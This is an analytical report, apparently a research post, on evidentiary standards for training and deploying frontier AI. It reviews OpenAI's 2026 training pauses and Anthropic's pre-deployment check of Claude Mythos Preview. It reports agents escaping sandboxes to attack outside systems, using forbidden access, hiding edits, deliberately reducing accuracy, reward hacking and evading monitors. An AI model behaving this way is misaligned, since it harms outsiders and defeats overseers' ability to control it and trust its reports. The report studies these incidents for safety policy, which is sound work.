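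In the earlier case of internal use with wide access, a *p* of 0.5 per cent is under the limit, and going ahead now is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,090 = 4.5. If a month's delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9, and tests during that month would catch half of all misaligned models without raising false alarms, waiting is worth 0.995 × 9 − 0.0025 × 1,090, or about 6.2. The developer should then wait, even though the model has already met the standard. If the tests would catch no misaligned models, waiting would be worth only 3.5 and the developer should go ahead.

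In the isolated sandbox, the loss is much smaller, so there is less to gain from waiting. With the same *p* and the same loss from delay, a month of perfect tests would only break even.

According to the OECD, waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A fixed delay in which nobody runs useful tests offers no opportunity to learn, and neither does a delay whose results can't change anything. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the value of safety tests depend on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

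### Evidence that comes only from the next stage

Unlike Arrow and Fisher's landowner, who learns by waiting, an AI developer often learns most by going ahead. For instance, Anthropic ran its 24-hour alignment check on Claude Mythos Preview before the wide internal use that could have supplied better evidence. A developer that insists on the best evidence before each stage may never reach the stage that produces that evidence.

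In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which it can't undo, or by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up in each period and is adjusted as the regulator learns more. For an AI developer, this suggests widening access in steps. A few staff might first use the model while it has no permission to change important code, and later steps would depend on what they found.

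The proof assumes that someone can enforce the cap, and in practice this is often the developer itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, also warns that taking a decision in stages preserves a real choice only if the firm has a credible right to stop and a limit on what it can lose in the meantime. An AI company that reorganises its research around a model during a trial may end the trial with neither.

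Even a well-run trial with narrow access tests the model only on what Carlsmith called safe inputs. Expanding access gradually will catch many ordinary failures while they can do little harm, but a model waiting for better access could pass every step until the last.

Bostrom is more optimistic about what developers can learn before deployment. Once a highly capable system exists, researchers can run it in a constrained environment, look for failures and perhaps use it to speed up safety work. He expects a "safety windfall" in the first weeks or months. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This supports a lower bar for isolated training than for use, as long as the isolation can contain the new system.

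Developers can also use conversations with an earlier model to forecast how a new one will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted how many replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. The researchers used these counts to forecast the new model's behaviour and checked the forecasts after release. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time.

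The forecasts were less accurate for exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the scoring used in training) that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. Their forecasts estimate how often a model misbehaves, not the probability that it is misaligned. Still, a 21-fold error in *p* would exceed the differences between the limits in the invented example, where the loosest is only about seven times the strictest.

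The method seems most useful for common failures in ordinary chat. The main forecasts excluded employee traffic, and a model that misbehaves only when it could get away with serious sabotage might never have that opportunity in a past conversation. Outsiders can try a weaker version with public data, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations could replace a company's private ones.

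### The case for a single bar

Setting a different bar for each decision requires knowing which decision the developer is making, and this is often unclear. Kwon and Casper note that a model helping with research is doing useful work while it is still being developed. It may go from an experiment to something the company relies on without staff ever deciding that it has been deployed. Staff may also keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools during this time. If they judge each change separately, every change may look too small to require a new assessment.

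Developers may also relabel their work as research if research has the lowest bar. Koppl made the same objection to a lower standard of proof for serial felons, arguing that if they became easier to convict, the police would have more reason to blame unsolved crimes on them.

A company also faces pressure to use a model once it exists. It has paid for the model, its staff want to work with it, and competitors may be close behind. In the race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a catastrophe does not affect when each competitor chooses to deploy, provided that all competitors would suffer it equally. A company has little reason to hold back alone if it expects to suffer just as much from a catastrophe that a rival causes.

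This last argument is the strongest. The looser limit for isolated training is justified only if a later check can keep the model in the sandbox. If the company is sure to use the model whatever the check finds, the decision to train it is also a decision to use it. In the invented example, training would then have to meet the 0.9 per cent limit.

A single risk limit for every decision would be a poor remedy for blurred stages. If every decision had to meet the 0.65 per cent limit for open weights, developers couldn't do much of the isolated work that might provide the missing evidence. With the 4.8 per cent limit for isolated training applied throughout, a model far too risky for wide internal access could be cleared for it. A bar tied to access would work better, because a new permission or tool would trigger a new assessment whatever staff called the work. It would also make relabelling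 harder, since logs can show what a model was able to reach. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover a system's whole life, and a developer could do this with one continuing case that has to get stronger as access grows. Such a bar wouldn't relieve the pressure to use a finished model, so the later check would still need the power to block its use.

### Where the formula fails

The formula gives very different answers depending on whose gains and losses it includes. Bostrom considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, counting only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. The benefit is then 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the acceptable risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Anyone who also counts future generations will put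 the loss far higher and may accept almost no risk, and testing cannot settle this disagreement.

A developer may also set the bar by its own gains and losses, even when most of the harm would fall on others. The firm Koh and Sanguanmoo describe needs a regulator because it can profit disproportionately from a technology or ignore some of the damage to society. The philosopher Toby Ord objects to developers deciding such matters for everyone else. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks ordinary evidentiary standards should apply when someone imposes enormous risks on strangers.

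The formula also treats misalignment as a yes-or-no property with a fixed loss, but real models may be misaligned in minor ways, or only in unusual situations. Both *p* and *q* depend on the model's abilities. A model that is good at hiding its goals is more likely to pass the tests, so the developer underestimates *p*. It is also harder to catch afterwards, so *q* goes up.

The worst problem is that *p* may be impossible to estimate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but there is no large group of similar frontier models whose true alignment we know. OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) looks at how to combine confidence in the parts of a safety case into confidence in its main claim, but says some doubt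 is likely to remain even when much of the case is well supported. A developer that writes "0.8 per cent" under these conditions may just be choosing the number that lets it go ahead.

One response is to plan for the worst value the evidence can't rule out. Gan does this for a different unknown, the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in terms of risk removed. In Gan's model, a regulator's promise to limit both risk and delay counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out.

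For a developer, this shifts attention to *q*. If the developer can't rule out a 5 per cent chance of misalignment, internal use in the invented example makes sense only if *q* is below about 0.9 per cent. Getting *q* that low means cutting the model's access until it is about as confined as in the isolated sandbox. Engineers can at least test part of this directly, by attacking the containment and monitoring to see what gets through. If the developer can't rule out a 10 per cent chance of misalignment, even a *q* of zero isn't enough, because the recoverable damage alone outweighs the benefit.

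## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 and the proposals to require proof before training goes on

A looser standard for training makes sense only while the sandbox contains the model. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and attacked other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused parts of its research twice in the following months, then proposed rules about what a developer should have to show before continuing training.

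### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents under test had acted on the internet without permission. Some were attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In others, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

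A company can't make a leaked image private again, even if it cleans its servers after an attack. Research had therefore caused at least some irreversible harm, although a sandbox is supposed to keep any loss small.

OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs for frontier models, and did not cover every other case in which a model used tools. It considered these two kinds of work the riskiest because they could combine strong models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. That ranking was reasonable, and METR and Apollo Research had argued for taking internal use just as seriously. But it sorted work by type, and a test with thousands of tool-using agents can have as much exposure as internal use once the sandbox fails to contain them.

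### Bad containment and bad behaviour

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed problems similar to OpenAI's, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta said that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error.

On 29 July Irregular, a firm that runs security tests on OpenAI's models, reported a fault in one of its tests. As OpenAI describes it, Irregular had instructed models to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated system, and had told them they had no internet access. An error gave them access anyway, and the name of one fictional target happened to match a real web domain. A model in that position has good reason to believe it is attacking an imaginary company on instructions. A perfectly aligned model might do the same,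 so preventing the incident required a better-built test rather than evidence about the model's goals.

If a model attacked a target it knew was real, the test would be much harder to blame. Suppose testers deliberately leave internet access on and tell a model that a certain person has nothing to do with the test, and the model attacks that person anyway. A stricter sandbox would protect that person but would not make the model any less willing to attack.

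### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all jobs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might have access to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Kahn dates that pause to late July. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August.

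A separate finding had held up work on Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But on 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure environments.

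OpenAI still ran smaller training runs and evaluations, continued the Astra work that already met the new security requirements, and moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

OpenAI had two different standards for resuming training. To end the two-week pause, it improved containment and oversight by strengthening its research environments, attacking them to look for weaknesses, and extending its monitoring to more jobs. For the largest run, it also wanted to study how models behaved in smaller runs and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This is a fairly unusual standard for continued training because it required evidence about how models would behave as well as a stronger sandbox.

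The blogger thezvi suspected that misalignment was the main reason for the whole response, and quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Altman's remark leaves little doubt that misalignment was one reason, but it doesn't show that misalignment was the main one, since most of the measures in OpenAI's statement restrict or monitor a model whatever its goals are.

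OpenAI did not say how much evidence the largest run would need. It planned to get some of it from smaller runs, but a larger run may produce behaviour that the smaller ones never showed. It was also extending its alignment training to more stages of reinforcement learning, which ought to make models behave better but may make test results less informative. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

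Training that teaches misaligned models to pass the tests could make a clean result much weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, and that every aligned model would pass the tests but only one misaligned model in ten would. A clean result then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2.4 per cent, which is below the 4.8 per cent limit for isolated training in the invented example. If training has taught half of all misaligned models to pass, the same result lowers it only to about 11 per cent.

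Anthropic initially thought it did not need a pause, saying in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 25 September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra.

### The September incident

Under the August measures, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would page staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the job if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work used.

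On 20 September an agent in a training run gained limited access to the internet. It sent queries to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task that it should have done offline. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under the August timetable, staff who couldn't dismiss the alarm should have paused the run within about 75 minutes of the breach, but it continued for about 165.

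Asking a chatbot for help with a search task meets the definition of misalignment, because OpenAI had not intended the agent to do it and would not have accepted it. But it looks like a shortcut and is far less alarming than an attack on another company.

The run already had a safety case. OpenAI said in the incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that the case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second was true but did not help much, because detecting a breach is useful only if somebody or something then stops the model, and OpenAI's summary of the case does not include an assumption that this would happen.

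An alarm does little to lower *q*, the chance of irreversible harm before anyone catches the model, if the job keeps running for hours. OpenAI has since built a central system for halting jobs, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. If monitoring flagged the same breach as quickly as before and staff decided at once, the model would run for about 16 minutes.

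### The second pause

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also paused inference with tools for those models, meaning any use in which they can do more than produce text. As the incident report words it, the pause still allowed OpenAI to run its most capable models without tools and did not apply to its less capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote more broadly on X that all inference for the most capable models had stopped. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

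Before resuming training, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack the system again to look for others. Neither condition concerned the model's goals, so training could have resumed on a model still inclined to do the same thing.

This is defensible for training in isolation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. A developer that required a complete alignment case for a half-trained model would never finish training it. Containment is also easier to test than a model's goals are. When OpenAI rebuilt its training environments to work offline and had its strongest models attack them, the models found new ways out. Engineers can fix weaknesses like these and test the fixes, but nobody has a comparable procedure for hidden goals.

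Better containment does remove one source of evidence about alignment, though. If no agent escapes the new environments, either the agents have stopped trying or they are still trying and failing. The difference matters little for containment but is central to alignment, so a developer has to count attempted escapes in its logs as well as successful ones.

More incidents may also have occurred in September than OpenAI reported. Kahn writes that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If it did, the conditions for ending the pause addressed only one of the ways agents misbehaved that weekend.

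### The guidelines of 28 September

During the second pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. It now held that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines' three parts cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes what each part requires.

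The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, people and automated tools should review the training data, and developers should adjust the graders that score a model's work. Agents should find and repair training tasks that a model could exploit for a high score. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. For containment, they should secure both the sandbox and the research infrastructure that hosts it, keep attacking both to find weaknesses, and store a tamper-proof record of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal deployment. Monitoring should miss few cases of known kinds of misaligned behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

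Under the operational part, someone who did not write the safety case writes a "dissent report" on any flaws in the case, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. The company should have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security hole.

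After a serious incident, researchers should try to find out how training produced the behaviour, for instance by removing parts of the training and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Employees can ask for the original records and for samples from the misaligned model. The company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them, and it did not claim that the resulting documents would be full safety cases. It calls such cases a "north star" because, it says, complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to argue about a model as rigorously as engineers argue about an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Aircraft designers can usually rely on how earlier aircraft performed, but an AI developer's evidence may come from a less capable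 model that lacked the ability in question.

Cotra's doubts go further, because she thinks researchers have not yet agreed on how to tell whether a stronger model would try to escape human control. She therefore considers it premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" safety cases. An auditor can check whether a sandbox has an internet connection, but there is not yet a similar way to check a claim that a model would never try to use one.

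Even so, a document that falls short of a full safety case can be useful. OpenAI had written down its assumptions about the September run, so it could identify which one had failed and stop other runs that might share the weakness. Without that document, it might have treated the incident as an isolated bug in one training environment.

### How high the guidelines set the bar

The guidelines are strictest about the default, which is that training stops unless someone makes the case for continuing. It stops if documentation is missing, an alarm goes unanswered, or a discovery undermines that case. The early frameworks often let a model keep training until someone found a problem, and this change in the default is probably the largest improvement.

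The proposals give much less detail about how strong the safety case must be. They don't set a maximum acceptable probability of misalignment or a minimum amount of evidence, so senior leaders would have to decide without a common threshold. The leaders could, for example, approve a safety case that puts the chance of misalignment at 10 per cent but argues that containment makes this tolerable.

The individual vetoes help only if the leaders judge independently. If each of three leaders independently had a 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw and acting on it, at least one would veto the run 87.5 per cent of the time. But these leaders work for the same company, read the same documents and know what the run has cost. If they tend to miss the same flaws, three vetoes may be little more effective than one. The dissent report is useful because it gives someone the job of disagreeing,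 although that person is also a member of staff.

The monitoring requirement has a similar gap. A system that catches known kinds of misbehaviour would probably detect a second attempt to reach a public chatbot, but it might miss a slow, quiet change to the training data if nobody had seen a model do that before.

### A limit on how capable models may become

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a broader rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI developers to agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their two principles. Developers would accept limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and they would have to show adequate safeguards before passing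 each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Shared rules would make careful developers less likely to fall behind.

The limit would apply even to an aligned model. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes their reason, that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", however well its developers have aligned it. People would have less need to control a model they knew was perfectly aligned, but developers only ever have an estimate of alignment, which becomes less reliable as the model becomes harder to understand. A capability limit would keep models within the range where people can still notice if the estimate was wrong.

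Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is close to the last claim on Apollo Research's list, that the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. Starting with monitoring is sensible because if it fails, much of the other evidence about a capable model's behaviour becomes hard to trust.

The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. As Constantin notes, it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is harsh but accurate for now, because a limit that has no starting value and that developers themselves could agree to loosen does not yet prevent anyone from training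 anything.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

To measure capability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gave probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually came next at position *i*. Then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

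A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25 per cent would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 50 per cent, its perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an upper limit on capability would be a lower limit on perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It is a single number that takes little compute to calculate, and developers can usually forecast it from smaller training runs. Such forecasts would partly answer thezvi's old objection to the Preparedness Framework, that a rule which applies once a model is critical lets the company build a critical model first. With a good forecast, a company could cancel the run before it started.

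Comparing companies' perplexities would require scoring their models on the same text, and per character rather than per token. If one developer's tokens are twice as long as another's, the same text has half as many of them, so the first developer's model would have a perplexity of 16 where the second's has 4, even though both predict the text equally well.

Even a fair comparison would miss much of what makes models capable. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how long they can work on a task, how well they use tools and how much computing power they spend on thinking. A developer close to the limit could also easily game the measure by making its model slightly worse at predicting the test text but no worse at anything that mattered.

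For misalignment, the bigger worry is that a limit on perplexity alone could push developers towards reinforcement learning, the training that most needs checking. Perplexity mainly reflects the first phase of training, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which can add abilities without improving the score. But reinforcement learning rewards models for getting results and can teach them to cheat. OpenAI was using it in both the training that it paused in the summer and the run that went wrong in September. Developers could reduce this problem by using other capability tests alongside perplexity, but they would then lose the single simple number that made it attractive.

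Perplexity also does not show when monitoring stops working. That depends on whether a model's reasoning is readable, how well the model can hide its intentions and how good the monitors are. Two models with the same perplexity could differ on all of these, so developers would need to test the safeguards directly whatever measure they chose.

Anthropic had meanwhile adopted a voluntary limit based on time, which Reece quotes. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, outside evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei does not think stopping AI development is feasible or desirable, but he wants to slow it down.

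This rule sets no standard of proof, because Anthropic doesn't have to prove anything to satisfy it. It directly delays one of the worst possibilities, that a misaligned model influences its successor before anyone has studied it, and Amodei says the aim is to give researchers more time for that study. But the rule as he describes it doesn't specify what they must find before the 14 days end. It also doesn't restrict other internal work, so a misaligned model could still have access to important systems from the first day.

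### Which models would pass

One way to tell whether a rule sets a bar for alignment or for containment is to imagine applying it to a misaligned model in a secure sandbox and to an aligned model in a leaky one.

| Rule | Misaligned model, secure sandbox | Aligned model, leaky sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the two-week pause in the summer | Could pass | Should fail |
| Starting the largest run on hold in August | Should fail if smaller runs reveal the problem | Should fail |
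| Ending the September pause | Could pass | Should fail |
| Continuing a run under the September guidelines | Could pass if the reviewers trust the containment | Should fail if the reviewers know of the leak |
| Passing a capability limit under the November proposal | Depends on the safeguards required | Depends on the safeguards required |

OpenAI's rules are mostly about containment. The one clear exception is the hold on its largest run, which had no stated pass mark. For the training decision alone, the emphasis on containment is about right, because containment keeps *q* low, engineers can test it, and the model may not yet have had the training that is supposed to align it.

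The emphasis on containment is riskier for the next stage, internal use. Good containment protects the outside world from a model during training, but the finished model then leaves the sandbox, and evidence that the sandbox held gives almost no indication of what the model will do with the company's source code. A developer that relies on containment during training therefore postpones most of the alignment question until internal use. OpenAI's three-stage scheme does call for alignment tests at that point, but by then the pressure to use the finished model will be strong.

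## Anthropic's 24-hour alignment check before internal use of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026 Anthropic held back the first working version of Claude Mythos Preview from general use within the company for 24 hours while it tested the model for signs of misalignment. It had not done this with any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its 7 April report on the model's abilities and safety tests, explains what the testers did and what they missed. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, called the check an important and overlooked detail.

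### Why Anthropic added the check

With earlier models, staff could start using a checkpoint as soon as it looked ready in tests run during training. Early checkpoints went straight into tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent works without asking a person to approve each step, and a classifier tries to block dangerous actions.

Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than most of Anthropic's previous releases, and the company expected this during training. It worried that a misaligned model inside its systems might damage its infrastructure or act against its interests. METR and Apollo Research had described much the same threat a year earlier.

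Anthropic's stated reason for the check is its concern about this particular model, not a threshold fixed in advance. A commenter on *joanv's shortform* infers that the company already had a hunch about how capable the model was. If the decision to run a check depends on a hunch, a developer that underestimates its next model's capabilities might not run one.

### About a dozen tests in a day

During the 24 hours only a small testing group could use the model. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including these:

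| Assessment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| An automated audit, in which another AI model puts the new one through simulated situations | Harmful or deceptive behaviour in many settings |
| A version of the audit that suppresses the model's internal awareness of being tested | Good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test |
| Tests of the ability to evade safeguards | Whether the model could get past monitoring if it tried |
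| Checks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous capabilities | Hidden abilities |
| Measurements of reasoning in a single pass through the network | How much the model can work out without writing anything down |
| A replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding agents | Likely behaviour in ordinary staff use |
| A review of recent behaviour in reinforcement learning | Bad habits picked up in training |
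| Attacks by security specialists | Willingness to steal the model's own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys |

The testers combined their findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. Anthropic mentions no outside reviewer at this stage.

### What the testers concluded

The testers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing misaligned goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test it told the user about a malicious instruction in its setup instead of following it. Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February.

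Anthropic also found that the model was meaningfully better than its predecessor at finishing a covert side task without a monitor flagging it. It could do much more reasoning without writing it down, which made hidden strategic thinking more plausible. It also sometimes misrepresented its work by inventing steps or inputs, or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic thought the model's competence made such behavior harder to spot in transcripts, though still detectable.

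After the check, Anthropic would rely largely on monitoring to catch anything the testers had missed, and it had just learned that this model was harder to monitor than the last one. That was a good reason to begin with narrower access. It may not have been a reason to keep the model from staff altogether, since the ability to hide things doesn't mean that a model has anything to hide.

### What happened once staff used the model

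Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time it posted internal technical material on a public GitHub page, which the employee had not wanted. Several times it searched the memory of running programs and found passwords or keys that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it.

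On rare occasions, it also tried to hide what it had done. Once it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the version history. Another time it came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method. It worked out its own answer and reasoned that its submission shouldn't be too accurate. When Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during these episodes, they found patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

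In the best-known incident, which happened during a test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, and the researcher received an unexpected email. The model also posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. It did not get access to its own weights or show that it could reach Anthropic's internal systems.

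Nearly all of the incidents, including all of the worst ones, involved versions of the model before the final one. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

Anthropic's automated monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the event, gives a rough indication of how rare the behaviour was. The figures below are upper limits on what it flagged in the internal traffic it covered.

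| Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions (single responses) |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Sharing confidential material through web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions |
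| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million Claude Code transcripts |

The pipeline flagged no sandbagging, openly malicious acts or long-running strategic deception. A successful cover-up would not appear in these figures, of course.

### Why the testers missed it

Anthropic admits that it discovered the most concerning behaviour only through monitored internal use, and gives several reasons. Its automated auditor has trouble simulating very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need many transcripts to see one. The small group with access also gave the model fewer kinds of work than the whole staff would have. Finally, the 24-hour deadline encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

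Most tests would have missed these behaviours simply because they were so rare. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens in 0.01 per cent of completions, testers need about 30,000 completions. At 0.0002 per cent they need 1.5 million, and for a cover-up that occurs once in a million transcripts they need 3 million. The replayed prompts may have helped testers find the more common behaviours, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it replayed. Testers can also set up situations designed to provoke a failure, which takes far fewer attempts if they guess the right situations.

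Some warning signs had appeared in training. The model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent, using the same technique as in the sandbox test. It used the access to download data that would let it cheat on the task. An automated reviewer also flagged the model for gaining unauthorised access in about 0.2 per cent of episodes. Anthropic published these figures in April, so the testers may not have had all of them in February.

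Anthropic acted on some of what it saw by rolling back three days of the model's reinforcement learning that month, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. But a developer can't tell from bad habits in training how a model will treat real systems. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

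### One day against six weeks

Anthropic published the full alignment assessment on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. The assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands more in targeted tests. It also automatically screened a large share of the transcripts from reinforcement learning and brought in outside testers such as Andon Labs. Anthropic held the assessment to its standard for a full public release, although it was giving the model only to selected partners for cybersecurity work.

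The contrast makes the February check look a little worse than it was. Anthropic tested the model continuously during the later stages of training, so some of the work for the full assessment probably came before the check. The full assessment also covers matters such as flattery of users, which hardly affect whether a model is safe to use inside the company. Some outsiders used earlier versions of the model in a pilot before the full assessment, and *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the launch partners had access well before 7 April.

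Even so, Anthropic did far less testing before internal use, which it had more reason to fear, than before external release. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, analyses six ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company. The analysis leaves out dangers that depend on external use, because so few outsiders had the model. Inside the company, staff were using it in research, model training and security, sometimes with little human interaction. Anthropic said that limits on the model's access were not enough on their own to rule out any of the six.

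Anthropic tested the model for a day before allowing internal use, which exposed the company to all six dangers. The much larger assessment accompanied a restricted release that added little to those dangers. If the standard of proof depended on reversibility and exposure, it would have been higher for internal use than for the release.

Anthropic couldn't have met that bar just by doing the April assessment in February, because some of that assessment's most important evidence came from the six weeks of internal use. The record of earlier models couldn't fully make up for the missing evidence either. Anthropic gave that record less weight than usual because the gap between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between previous releases.

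### Whether Anthropic repeated the check

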